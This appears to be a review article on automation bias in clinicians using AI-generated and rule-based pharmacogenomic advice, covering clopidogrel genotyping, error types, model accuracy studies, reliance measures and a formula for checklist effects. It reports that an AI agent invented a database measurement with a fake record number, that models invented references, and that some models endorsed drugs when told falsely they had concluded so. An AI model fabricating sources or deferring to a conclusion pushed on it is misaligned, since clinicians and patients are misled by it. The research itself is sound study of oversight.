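# Automation bias in clinicians who receive AI-generated genomic recommendations, and whether acknowledgment checklists reduce it

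## How genomic advice reaches a prescriber, and what automation bias is

Pharmacogenomics is the use of a patient's genetic variants to choose a drug or dose. Genes affect how quickly the body activates or clears many common medicines, so a dose that suits one patient may fail or harm another. Few prescribers can remember which variant matters for which drug. Some hospitals therefore use clinical decision support, software that uses fixed rules or AI to give clinicians patient-specific advice or warnings.

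Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of finding and weighing information oneself. A clinician may prescribe what the software recommends even though the patient's chart shows it is wrong, or may miss a danger because no warning appeared. Hospitals often respond by adding a box to tick or a form to fill in. They can easily check whether clinicians complete these steps, but it is much harder to establish whether the steps make prescribing more accurate.

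### From blood sample to prescription

Clopidogrel, a drug that keeps platelets from clumping into clots, is an example of how genomic advice reaches a prescriber. Doctors prescribe it after heart attacks and strokes and after placing stents in coronary arteries. It is a prodrug, meaning it is inactive until the liver converts it into an active form. The liver converts only about 15% of a dose, according to the UK guideline *CYP2C19 genotype testing for clopidogrel* (Dello Russo, Frater and colleagues, 2025). The conversion depends mainly on one liver enzyme, CYP2C19.

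Everyone inherits two copies of the gene for this enzyme. Laboratories label its known versions with a star and a number. The \*1 version works normally, \*2 and \*3 yield no working enzyme, and \*17 raises the enzyme's activity. The laboratory uses the patient's pair of versions, called the genotype, to predict how well the patient will process the drug. Prescribing guidelines base their advice on this prediction, called the metaboliser phenotype. For a patient with coronary artery disease, the UK guideline connects genotype, phenotype and prescribing advice as follows.

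| Genotype | Predicted phenotype | Advice on clopidogrel |
|---|---|---|
| \*17/\*17 | Ultrarapid metaboliser | No change on genetic grounds |
| \*1/\*17 | Rapid metaboliser | No change on genetic grounds |
| \*1/\*1 | Normal metaboliser | Standard dose, 75 mg once daily |
| \*1/\*2, \*1/\*3, \*2/\*17, \*3/\*17 | Intermediate metaboliser | Consider ticagrelor or prasugrel instead, with aspirin |
| \*2/\*2, \*2/\*3, \*3/\*3 | Poor metaboliser | Avoid; consider ticagrelor or prasugrel instead, with aspirin |

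Non-working copies are common. According to the guideline, intermediate metabolisers make up about 26% of people of European ancestry and 46% of East Asians, and poor metabolisers make up 2.4% and 13%. The guideline also cites a meta-analysis of patients who took clopidogrel after a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (a brief, stroke-like episode). Of those with a non-working copy, 12% later had a stroke, compared with 5.8% of the others.

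The test starts with a blood sample or a cheek swab. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the hospital's own laboratory runs the sample on an array that covers 240 gene versions and returns a result in two weeks (Tamraz, Shin and colleagues, 2024, *Clinical Implementation of Preemptive Pharmacogenomics Testing for Personalized Medicine*). The UK guideline recommends that laboratories return results within five days. A patient with a new stroke cannot wait even that long, so the guideline recommends that doctors start treatment and revise it when the result arrives. Genomic advice may therefore concern a drug the patient already takes.

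The result then has to enter the health record in a form that software can read. The UK guideline suggests a standard code for each phenotype. At UCSF, the record system automatically turns the laboratory result into a "genomic indicator", a label such as "CYP2C19 poor metabolizer". When a doctor orders clopidogrel for a patient with that label, a warning appears on the ordering screen. Each UCSF warning shows the recommendation, the phenotype that triggered the warning and the clinical importance of the interaction, but not the genotype. A doctor who wants to check the translation from genotype to phenotype has to look elsewhere in the record, which takes some practice. In *Optimizing pharmacogenomic clinical decision support* (2026), a usability study at UF Health in Florida, ten prescribers reached the page of genomic indicators significantly faster on their second attempt than on their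 first.

The doctor makes the final choice, which depends on more than the genotype. An intermediate metaboliser with a new stent can take prasugrel, but the drug is unsafe after a stroke. For intermediate metabolisers with a recent stroke, the UK guideline suggests aspirin with dipyridamole as one alternative. Guidelines also differ. The Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium (CPIC), an international body whose recommendations many hospitals build into their software, advises against standard-dose clopidogrel for intermediate metabolisers who need a stent. The Dutch Pharmacogenetics Working Group also allows a doubled dose, which CPIC does not support.

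Cardiologists dispute the value of using CYP2C19 genotype to guide clopidogrel treatment. *Challenges and prospects of CYP2C19 genotype-guided clopidogrel therapy* (Wang, Fu and Zhang, 2026) reviews the mixed trial results. The largest trial in the review, TAILOR-PCI, compared genotype-guided with conventional treatment among 5,302 patients and found no significant difference in heart attacks, strokes and related events. Anyone who calls a recommendation "wrong" therefore has to specify the guideline, version and condition they are judging it against.

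### Fixed rules, prediction models and language models

The genomic advice that hospitals routinely deliver comes from fixed rules. Each rule pairs a phenotype with a drug, and the software displays a prepared text when both appear in a patient's record. UCSF's team wrote more than 230 of these warnings, covering 56 drugs and 15 genes, and turned them on in May 2023. At Sanford Health, a US hospital group, rules for anti-inflammatory painkillers produced 2,361 alerts for 978 patients between May 2020 and December 2024, according to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. Some hospitals instead provide a report that doctors can open. *Results of the ACCOuNT Trial* describes a system at three institutions whose report marked each drug red, yellow or green for the patient's genes.

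Such systems are routine only in hospitals that have built them. Dello Russo, Venetucci and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Visibility and Perception of the Clinical Relevance of Clopidogrel Pharmacogenetics*, observe that doctors rarely order the CYP2C19 test before prescribing clopidogrel. They reviewed 14 cardiology guidelines and found that none cited the pharmacogenetic guidelines.

Prediction models combine many markers into one estimate of how a patient will respond. For clopidogrel, Wang and colleagues describe the ABCD-GENE score, which adds age, body mass index, diabetes and chronic kidney disease to the CYP2C19 genotype to find patients whose platelets stay active despite the drug. They also report a three-gene model from a Puerto Rican population that predicted response better than single-gene models. These tools are used mostly in research. *From polygenic risk to digital twins*,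 a review of cardiovascular medicine, calls for larger groups of patients with detailed records of drug exposure and outcome, and notes that the genetic effects are often modest.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can write a recommendation in prose from a genetic report and a medical history. Researchers are still testing them for this purpose, so far on prepared questions and invented patients:

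- Rector, Minor and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Pharmacogenomics Generative Artificial Intelligence Query Prompts Using Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, put 260 questions to Sherpa Rx, a tool that retrieves CPIC guideline text before it answers. Its answers averaged 4.9 out of 5 for accuracy.
- A Stanford team had GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, write consult notes from synthetic laboratory reports. Human experts rated the notes highly, at 0.91 overall, but *Comparing LLM Output to Physician Notes for Pharmacogenomics* also records that the model failed to allow for phenoconversion, the change in a patient's real metabolism when another drug blocks the enzyme. A validation with data from real patients was under way.
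- Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026), in *From Mutation to Medication*, turned from inherited genes to tumour mutations. They asked language models about cancer drugs that a curated database lists as ineffective against the patient's mutation. On the main set of 312 cases, the models endorsed the drug in 21.8% to 81.4%.

The highest rate in Ashrafi and Daneshjou's study came from a model that also endorsed 82.3% of the drugs that should have worked, so it was endorsing almost any drug. Where a second database confirmed the resistance, four of the models endorsed the drug in 2.4% of cases or fewer.

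Rule-based and AI-generated advice are becoming harder to tell apart. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Clinical Guideline Information Using Two Large Language Models*, tested language models for extracting new recommendations from guidelines to keep decision support up to date. If decision support were updated this way, a prescriber could see an ordinary-looking alert whose content came partly from a language model.

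The source of the advice matters when designing a review step because it determines what a clinician can check. A clinician can trace a fixed rule to one row of a published table, but a score built from several genes and clinical measurements has no such row. A language model gives reasons for its recommendation, and the clinician has to compare them with the laboratory report and the guideline because fluent text can contain mistakes.

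### Automation bias and its two errors

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it among clinicians. In the formal definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software). A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Reaching decisions this way can lead to two kinds of error.

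A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. An invented patient in *PillHarmonics*, an article about a prototype that merges genetic warnings with other drug warnings, shows how one could happen. He is an 80-year-old man with a heart attack who has the genotype \*1/\*2 and takes rifampicin for tuberculosis. A rule that used only his genotype would recommend ticagrelor in place of clopidogrel. But rifampicin lowers the level of ticagrelor in the blood and strengthens the effect of clopidogrel, so the switch might leave him with less protection. A doctor who accepts the switch without reading his medication list, which includes the rifampicin, makes a commission error.

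An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. *PillHarmonics* points out that genetic results often reach the record only as PDF files, which ordering software cannot act on. Suppose an outside laboratory's PDF identifies a patient as a poor metaboliser. A doctor orders clopidogrel, sees no warning, concludes that the patient's genes are not a problem and never opens the file. If the doctor would have opened it in a hospital without alerts, having alerts has made the prescribing worse. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* showed that both errors occur in simulated prescribing with rule-based alerts. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors, and incorrect ones increased them.

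It makes sense to blame automation bias only when the clinician could have found contrary information but relied on the advice instead of looking. A prescriber who knows that the hospital's rules match the current guideline, looks at the patient's other drugs and then accepts the alert has used a reliable tool sensibly. Bad results can also occur without automation bias. Wang and colleagues note that common tests look mainly for gene versions such as \*2 and \*3, and can therefore label a person with a rare non-working version, such as \*4 or \*8, a normal metaboliser. A doctor who prescribes clopidogrel because of that report has followed wrong advice, but the chart may hold nothing that would expose the mistake.

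Clinicians can also ignore good advice. Human-factors researchers call this disuse, and they call over-reliance misuse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI in software security that reviews this research, notes that false alarms often cause disuse. Both failures can occur in the same clinic, according to *MDEF-AI*, a proposal for evaluating clinical AI. The goal is therefore calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the tool's actual accuracy. A safeguard that led doctors to reject every alert would eliminate commission errors but leave poor metabolisers on clopidogrel.

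Rejecting an alert is not always disuse, because a patient's own history with a drug can be better evidence than a prediction from genes. In *Pharmacogenomic panel testing for personalized supportive oncology*, Nguyen, Morris and colleagues (2026) studied rule-based genomic alerts at a US cancer centre. Clinicians there overrode 7 of 26 alerts (27%) on the ground that the patient had already tolerated the drug or responded to it.

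Language models may worsen automation bias, because confident prose can make weak advice seem well founded. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes this as plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### The safeguards

European law requires human oversight of high-risk diagnostic AI. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that a person's place in the workflow is not enough, since people who rely on a system may gradually lose the ability to check it, and that the design has to keep their review active. Hospitals and researchers have five main devices for doing so:

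- An acknowledgment checkbox is a box the clinician must tick to confirm having read, reviewed or accepted responsibility for the advice.
- An override reason is an explanation the system demands when a clinician rejects its advice.
- A written justification is a short account, in the clinician's own words, of why the decision suits the patient.
- A structured review template is a form that asks for specific findings, such as the genotype on the laboratory report, before the clinician signs the decision.
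- "Own answer first" means that the clinician records a decision before seeing the software's advice.

UCSF has a separate alert that suggests a genetic test for patients who have not had one. A doctor who declines must pick one of four "acknowledgment reasons". The name is misleading because these are override reasons, which add work only for doctors who decline.

Studies of genomic advice mostly examine how clinicians respond to live rule-based alerts. The evidence on over-reliance and these safeguards comes mostly from diagnosis and other prescribing tasks.

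## The errors a reviewer has to catch

Genomic advice depends on whose sample the laboratory tested, which gene versions it found, how those versions affect the patient's metabolism, what the guideline recommends, and what other drugs and illnesses the patient has. A mistake about any of these can make the advice wrong. Often the mistake is not visible in the advice itself, so a reviewer has to know where each kind would show up.

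### Where errors enter

Software can base a recommendation on the wrong genotype. The DPYD gene, for example, codes for an enzyme that breaks down fluoropyrimidines, a family of chemotherapy drugs that includes capecitabine. Patients with one faulty copy often start on half the usual dose because a full dose can poison them. A language model that overlooks the faulty copy in a laboratory report will recommend the full dose. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, missed 4% of the variants when Genome Medical (2025) used it to extract test results from genetic counselling notes. Models can also replace one finding with another. In *When AI joins the table*, a 2026 study of treatment advice for sarcoma, a model reported a translocation (an exchange of material between chromosomes) in a tumour whose records documented extra copies of the MDM2 gene. If a laboratory swaps two samples or a clerk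 files a PDF in the wrong record, the software may work from a correct genotype that belongs to someone else.

The next step is translating the genotype into a metaboliser status. The UK guideline classes a patient with the CYP2C19 genotype \*2/\*17 as an intermediate metaboliser and suggests considering a drug other than clopidogrel. A report that assumed the overactive \*17 copy made up for the nonfunctional \*2 copy would call the patient a normal metaboliser and leave clopidogrel at the standard dose. Such disagreements occur without AI. *Variability Between Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium (CPIC®) Guidelines and a Commercial Pharmacogenetics Laboratory* examined patients whose doctors had ordered gene panels to guide psychiatric prescribing. The laboratory's translation conflicted with CPIC's for 28.8% of CYP2D6 genotypes and 32.2% of CYP2C19 genotypes, and some of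 the conflicts could change the recommended treatment.

Advice may also cite a guideline that has since changed, or one that does not exist. A model might, for example, attribute the Dutch group's doubled dose of clopidogrel to CPIC. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (2026), two models drafted plausible-looking updates to a lymphoma guideline, but the GPT model invented 12 studies and gave wrong data from real ones in 15 places. Berman (2025) found in *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards* that Llama-2, an earlier model, invented 17% of the references it gave for tumour-board patients.

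One drug can change how a patient's body processes another. Codeine relieves pain only after the enzyme CYP2D6 has turned some of it into morphine. The antidepressant paroxetine blocks CYP2D6, so codeine may give little relief to a patient taking both drugs, even if the patient's genes predict normal metabolism. According to *Comparing LLM Output to Physician Notes for Pharmacogenomics*, GPT-4.5 missed this effect, called phenoconversion, and had trouble reaching a clear recommendation for drugs affected by several genes.

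Even a careful reader can easily miss some of these interactions. *PillHarmonics* gives the example of tacrolimus, which prevents the rejection of a transplanted organ, taken with the epilepsy drug phenytoin. Phenytoin makes the body break down tacrolimus faster. This effect can be stronger in people with reduced CYP2C9 activity because they clear phenytoin slowly, so the relevant gene is one that affects phenytoin. The web tool *Sequence2Script* handles phenoconversion with a fixed rule. It adjusts the phenotype for the patient's other drugs and then looks up the recommendation, but it can only adjust for drugs that someone has entered.

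A recommendation can be right about a patient's drug metabolism and still be wrong for the patient, such as prasugrel for someone who has had a stroke. Reduced kidney function may also require a lower dose even when the genetic result supports a higher one. In the sarcoma study, a model recommended postoperative radiotherapy for a patient who had not had surgery.

A recommendation can also be accurate in every sentence but leave out the best treatment. Leukaemia cells with the ABL1 mutation T315I resist the drug imatinib, but ponatinib works against them. A recommendation that rules out imatinib without mentioning ponatinib would be accurate but incomplete. In *Chatbot assistance in precision oncology treatment decision-making*, Burnette, Fletcher and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on 50 patient scenarios with tumour-gene data. The chatbots' advice was mostly accurate, but they occasionally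 omitted key treatments.

### Errors that do not show in the text

A reviewer who reads only the AI's recommendation can catch a contradiction within it or a claim that conflicts with what they already know. To catch most of the errors above, the reviewer has to consult another document.

| Error | Does it show in the AI's text? | What to check | Who is best placed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype misread | No | Original laboratory report | Pharmacist or prescriber |
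| Genotype from another patient | No | Name and date of birth on the report; sample records | Laboratory; prescriber if the names differ |
| Wrong translation to metabolism | Only if the text gives the genotype | Laboratory report and CPIC's translation table | Pharmacist or laboratory |
| Outdated or invented guideline | Only to a reader who knows the guideline | The current guideline itself | Pharmacist |
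| Another drug alters metabolism | Only if the text names the drug | Current medication list | Pharmacist |
| Kidney function or contraindication ignored | Only if the text mentions the condition | Recent blood tests and medical history | Prescriber |
| Relevant option left out | No | Current guideline or drug database | Pharmacist or specialist |

A sample swap is the hardest of these errors to find. If it happened before the test, the laboratory report shows the wrong genotype under the right name, and every later document repeats the error. Only a repeat test or a conflict with an earlier result would reveal the mistake, so a form that the prescriber fills in when ordering cannot catch it.

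Errors of translation are much easier to check. *Incorporation of Pharmacogenomics into Routine Clinical Practice* (2014) explains that CPIC's guidelines contain the information needed to convert a genotype into a phenotype. But the prescriber may not know where to look. For *Design Principles and Clinician Preferences for Pharmacogenomic Clinical Decision Support Alerts*, Herr, Nelson and Starren (2020) interviewed eight clinicians who had used live genomic alerts. These clinicians reported that they were largely unfamiliar with CPIC's recommendations and trusted their professional societies and reference works such as UpToDate. A pharmacist who regularly works with the guidelines is more likely to notice when an alert misstates one.

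Citations can give false reassurance. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes a case in which the AI agent Biomni was asked whether the chemical database ChEMBL held any measurement of the heart drug amiodarone against the protein EGFR. The database held none, but Biomni supplied a measurement with the correct unit, a suitable cell line and a record number. Only someone who tried to open the record would have found that the number matched nothing in the database. The answer would have passed a checklist item on whether the advice "cites a source".

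A model can also recommend a drug even though, when asked separately, it states the fact that rules the drug out. In their November 2026 study of tumour mutations that cause drug resistance, Ashrafi and Daneshjou asked seven models in one session whether a mutation caused resistance and in another whether the drug was suitable. GPT-4o still endorsed the drug in 60.5% of the cases where it had affirmed the resistance, and the corresponding figure for Claude Opus 5 was 9.9%. Because the two answers came from separate sessions, a clinician reading only the recommendation would not have seen the conflict.

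Asking a model to check itself may not catch an error, because susceptible models follow whatever conclusion the prompt attributes to them. When Ashrafi and Daneshjou quoted a model's own correct finding of resistance back to it, endorsement of the drug fell to 3.5% or less. When they told each model that it had reached the opposite conclusion, GPT-4o endorsed the drug in 95.2% of the same cases, but Claude Opus 5 did so in only 17.6%. The study did not test mistaken summaries pasted from the chart, but if models follow those too, an early error could pass straight into the recommendation.

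### How accurate the models are

Early scores on pharmacogenomic questions were low and are now mainly of historical interest. In *PGxQA*, a paper for a 2025 conference, Keat, Venkatesh and colleagues generated questions from CPIC's database and had models answer from memory. GPT-4o chose the correct phenotype for a genotype 43% of the time and the correct type of advice (avoid the drug, change the dose or change nothing) 56% of the time. Four experts rated its answers to 15 free-form questions 3.9 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 4.9 for human-written answers. A few of its answers were dangerous, including one about tacrolimus in liver transplantation.

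Models do better when given the relevant text. Hsu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro 385 guideline recommendations to classify, and the models agreed with human experts on 93.5% and 92.7%. This was an easier task than recalling the advice, so the text does not explain all of the improvement over the earlier scores. The researchers ran each recommendation 20 times, and 97.8% of GPT-4o's responses were consistent. Since it got 25 of the 385 wrong, it must have repeated most of its wrong answers, so a reviewer who asked twice would miss most of them.

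Most results from 2026 concern tumour mutations. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, built ClinGeX, a system that uses a language model to consult databases and guidelines. In one test, it graded the evidence linking variants to drugs, and some of the variants were inherited. Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMTB-Audit*, gave models finished treatment recommendations for invented lung cancer patients and asked whether the evidence supported each recommendation. *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* compared ChatGPT-5's advice with that of a tumour board, a panel of specialists who agree on a patient's treatment.

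| Study and date | Model | Cases | Reference standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashrafi and Daneshjou, November 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 312 drug-resistant mutations | CIViC, a curated database | Endorsed the drug in 23.7%, strongly in 4.5% |
| Ashrafi and Daneshjou, November 2026 | GPT-5 | The same 312 | CIViC | Strongly recommended the drug in 11.9% |
| Zheng and colleagues, October 2026 | ClinGeX, running on DeepSeek-V4 | 78 variant–drug pairs | Three curated databases | 72.3% agreement; complete answer correct in 57.7% |
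| Ashrafi and colleagues, October 2026 | GPT-4o with a checklist in its prompt | 500 invented lung cancer cases | Labels drawn from public evidence | Caught 98% of unsupported treatments |
| *Feasibility and Concordance*, June 2026 | ChatGPT-5 | 242 gynaecological cancer cases | Two blinded raters | 56.8% of ratings "completely appropriate", against 71.4% for the board |

The 98% accuracy score in the lung cancer study does not show that GPT-4o failed on the cases that most needed a clinician's judgement. In 60 cases, the drug suited the mutation but an oncologist needed to review its use, for instance because the patient was very frail or had already had many treatments. The correct label for these cases was "partially supported". GPT-4o, with the checklist in its prompt, never gave them that label. It approved 31 outright and rejected the other 29. A fixed-rule program that the same researchers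 wrote for the benchmark labelled 93% of them correctly. GPT-4o was already an old model when the researchers ran the test in June and July 2026, so newer models may do better.

ChatGPT-5's main problem in the gynaecological study was inconsistency. Its advice was fully reproducible in only 37.2% of cases, and it did significantly worse on genetic testing questions than on others. A reviewer who ran the same case twice would often have seen that the advice was unsettled. But Hsu and colleagues' result shows that agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that the advice is right.

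Supplying the right evidence removes many errors but not all. When Ashrafi and Daneshjou added the correct database entry to the prompt, strong recommendations for drugs with evidence of resistance fell to between 0.3% and 3.5% in the seven models they tested this way. The models still endorsed the drug in 6.1% to 23.1% of cases, mostly by suggesting that the doctor "consider" it, which may be defensible when the evidence of resistance is weak. Adding the entry nearly gave the models the answer, whereas a deployed system would have to find the entry itself. Jun, Tanaka and Johri reported in 2026 that a model that retrieved entries from a cancer-drug database reached up to 95% accuracy on synthetic questions, and 93% on questions from practising oncologists.

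All these scores depend on which database is used as the reference. OpenAI's o4-mini endorsed 21.8% of the resisted drugs when the reference was CIViC and 1.8% when it was the Cancer Genome Interpreter. A third database, OncoKB, had assessments for 175 of CIViC's resistance cases and confirmed only 41 of them. Database entries can also cause scoring errors if a program uses them without proper filtering. Before Ashrafi and Daneshjou filtered their data, one entry would have marked ponatinib as wrong for the T315I mutation, even though the drug treats cancers with that mutation.

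*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* points out that a tumour board's decision reflects local practice and the individual patient, so a model that disagrees with the board has not necessarily made a mistake. A hospital measuring its own error rate needs to separate advice that contradicts the chart or the chosen guideline, which a reviewer can fairly be expected to catch, from advice on which experts differ.

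### Why better systems can be harder to supervise

Newer models generally make fewer mistakes. *Performance of GPT-based large language models in hepatocellular carcinoma stratification*, a June 2026 study of liver cancer treatment that did not involve genomics, tested models on 106 cases. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4 gave wrong advice in 30.2% or 35.8% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 13.2% or 17.0%, though not every comparison was statistically significant.

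Fewer errors are good for patients, but they give reviewers less practice at catching them. A pharmacist who reviews 20 recommendations a week reviews about 1,000 a year. If 30% were wrong, the pharmacist would see six errors a week and soon learn what they look like. If 2% were wrong, the pharmacist would see about 20 a year, or about three of each of the seven kinds in the table above if they were spread evenly. Most weeks there would be no errors to find, so a busy pharmacist would have good reason to check less.

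The hospital also finds it harder to notice when reviewers have stopped checking. With a 2% error rate, someone who approves everything without reading it is right 98% of the time. An audit of 100 approved recommendations would contain about two errors, too few to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one. This is the reason to use seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong recommendations placed in a simulation to see whether clinicians catch them.

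The errors that remain may also be harder to catch. In Ashrafi and Daneshjou's main set of cases, eight of nine models became worse at telling resistance from sensitivity as the published evidence grew weaker, which leaves the reviewer with the cases where the literature helps least. Specialists find such work difficult without AI too. In Zheng and colleagues' study of tumour cases, an expert panel accepted the conclusions of 15 professionals in only 31.1% of assessments when they worked alone, compared with 64.4% when they used ClinGeX.

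Once a model is more accurate than its reviewer, the reviewer's disagreement becomes a less reliable sign that the model is wrong. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) tested models and pharmacists on multiple-choice questions about reviewing non-genomic prescriptions. Grok-4 answered 94.1% correctly, and the most senior group of pharmacists answered 90.2% correctly. If a pharmacist from that group had overruled the model at every disagreement, the score would have fallen to 90.2% on average.

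Unlike a model answering an exam question, a prescribing system may not have all the information it needs. It may lack the outside laboratory's PDF or the letter that mentions an old stroke. A reviewer who opens those documents can find mistakes that even a more accurate model could not have avoided without them. Rereading the recommendation to judge whether it sounds right adds much less.

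## Measuring over-reliance and its effect on prescribing accuracy

Prescribing software can usually report how often clinicians accept its recommendations, but this rate doesn't measure automation bias because it counts correct and wrong recommendations together. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 recommendations, 90 of them correct, and both have a 90% acceptance rate. The first accepts the 90 correct ones and finds the right treatment for the other ten patients, so all 100 prescriptions are right. The second accepts all ten wrong recommendations and replaces ten correct ones with wrong treatments, so only 80 prescriptions are right.

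Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) showed in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that, for yes-or-no decisions, if an AI is right in 70% of cases and people accept 70% of its advice, their final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Accuracy can also mislead when nobody measures reliance. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, two changes to a system both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, but with one, people reject every wrong recommendation and many correct ones, while with the other, they accept every wrong recommendation and most of the correct ones.

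### Recording an answer before and after the advice

Counting acceptance separately for correct and wrong advice helps, but it still doesn't distinguish influence from agreement. A clinician who has already decided against clopidogrel for a poor metaboliser will accept an alert that advises against it, even though the alert didn't change the decision. To measure influence, researchers need to know what the clinician would have done without the advice.

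Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer without help, then see advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong, and then give a final answer. Their framework yields two measures:

- Adoption of correct advice (r) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the advice, among those where the person was first wrong and the advice was right.
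- Resistance to wrong advice (s) is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, among those where the person was first right and the advice was wrong.

A clinician who accepts every recommendation has an r of 100% and an s of zero, and these values are reversed for one who ignores the software.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, applied these measures to 46 physicians who answered dermatology questions with help from CORA, a language-model system that cites its sources. They reported counts for all four combinations of first answer and advice.

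| Physician's first answer | CORA's advice | Decisions | Right at the end | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | None |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | r = 64.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | s = 64.6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | None |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but when CORA contradicted a physician's correct answer, the physician abandoned it in 17 of 48 cases. The estimate of s, the share of correct answers physicians kept, is imprecise because it rests on only 48 decisions (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%).

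Some studies report automation bias as a share of all decisions, which gives a much smaller number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 aided assessments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after wrong advice. The paper reports this as an automation bias rate of 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so the other 93% is not the share of wrong advice that the experts resisted.

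Recording a first answer has drawbacks. People sometimes correct themselves on a second look, and Chanda and colleagues had no group that answered twice without advice to measure this. Their physicians also rated CORA's citations before answering again, which may have changed how they used the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may cling to a first answer, and that many real decisions do not begin with one. Such an experiment could therefore overestimate how much doctors resist advice in a clinic where the alert appears before they have formed a view. The two-week gap in the pathology study makes clinging less likely, but an expert's estimate may change in that time for reasons unrelated to the AI.

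When the advice is a dose, researchers can also measure how far the clinician moved toward it. Rosbach and colleagues describe the "weight of advice", which divides the change in a person's answer by the distance between the first answer and the advice. If a doctor first chooses 100 mg, sees advice to give 50 mg and settles on 60 mg, the weight is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. The weight measures the advice's influence, but a hospital needs a reference dose to know whether the change was an improvement.

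### Comparing groups that receive different advice

Researchers who randomize the advice can avoid asking participants for a first answer before showing it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested rule-based alerts by giving 120 medical students nine prescribing scenarios each. The study randomly assigned scenarios to have correct alerts, incorrect alerts or no alerts. The students worked through each scenario once, as they would in a clinic, so reconsidering an earlier answer could not explain differences between these conditions.

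This design cannot identify which individual answers the advice changed, but it can estimate r and s for a group. Suppose clinicians are right in 60% of cases without advice, 88% with correct advice and 30% with wrong advice. Correct advice raises accuracy by 28 percentage points out of a possible 40, so r is 0.70. With wrong advice, accuracy falls to 30%, half of the original 60%, so s is 0.50. The calculation assumes that correct advice never turns a right answer wrong and that wrong advice never turns a wrong answer right.

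Measuring the harm from bad advice requires a group that receives no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial that randomized 44 physicians to receive either ordinary advice from a language model or advice with deliberate errors in three of six diagnostic vignettes (short written cases). The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately, but this comparison combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of help from good advice. In the example above, the gap between the groups given good and bad advice would be 58 points, of which only 30 are harm from the bad advice.

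Both designs can also measure omission errors if researchers treat the absence of an alert as advice that the order is safe. In the students' incorrect scenarios, the software missed a dangerous order and flagged a safe one.

### From reliance to prescribing accuracy

A hospital ultimately cares about prescribing accuracy, the share of decisions that match a reference answer fixed in advance. Accuracy depends on r and s, as well as on how often clinicians are right unaided (a) and how often the advice is correct (p).

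When the advice is correct, clinicians end up right if they were right already, which happens with probability a, or if they were wrong and switched, which has probability (1 − a)r. When the advice is wrong, they end up right only if they were right first and kept their answer, which has probability as. Weighting these two situations by how often they occur gives:

Final accuracy = p[a + (1 − a)r] + (1 − p)as

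A clinician who accepts everything is exactly as accurate as the software (p), and one who ignores it is as accurate as before (a).

The formula assumes that clinicians are equally likely to be right unaided whether or not the advice is correct. This is doubtful because clinicians and software can both get hard cases wrong. Chanda and colleagues' physicians were right unaided in 73% of the cases that CORA got right but only 52% of those it got wrong. From their overall figures, the formula predicts a final accuracy of 84.1%, but the actual accuracy was 82.6%. About half of the difference arises because physicians and CORA tended to get the same cases wrong. The rest comes from six decisions in which physicians abandoned a right answer even though CORA's advice matched it.

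The formula also assumes that nobody reaches the right answer when both the clinician and the advice are wrong. This held in all 44 such cases in the dermatology study. It may not hold for a good structured review of genomic advice, because a clinician who opens the laboratory report to check the advice may find their own mistake.

### When a checklist helps and when it hurts

Suppose clinicians choose the right drug and dose in 60% of cases unaided, and 90% of the software's recommendations are correct. The clinicians adopt correct advice in 70% of the cases where they were initially wrong, and resist wrong advice in 50% of the cases where they were initially right. The formula gives a final accuracy of 82.2%.

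The hospital then introduces a checklist that makes clinicians more sceptical. Resistance to wrong advice rises from 50% to 70%, while adoption of correct advice falls from 70% to 65%. Yet accuracy falls to 81.6%. The table below shows the number of correct final decisions per 1,000.

| How the clinician reached the right decision | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Right first, and the advice agreed | 540 | 540 |
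| Wrong first, then adopted correct advice | 252 | 234 |
| Right first, and resisted wrong advice | 30 | 42 |
| Total | 822 | 816 |

Per 1,000 decisions, the checklist prevents 12 errors and causes 18. Rejecting good advice could cause an error in 360 of those decisions, while resisting bad advice could prevent one in only 60, so even a small drop in the adoption of good advice can outweigh that benefit.

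If only 80% of the advice were correct, the same checklist would save 24 decisions and spoil 16. Accuracy would rise by 0.8 points, from 76.4% to 77.2%. The gains and losses balance when

p = a × (rise in s) ÷ [a × (rise in s) + (1 − a) × (fall in r)]

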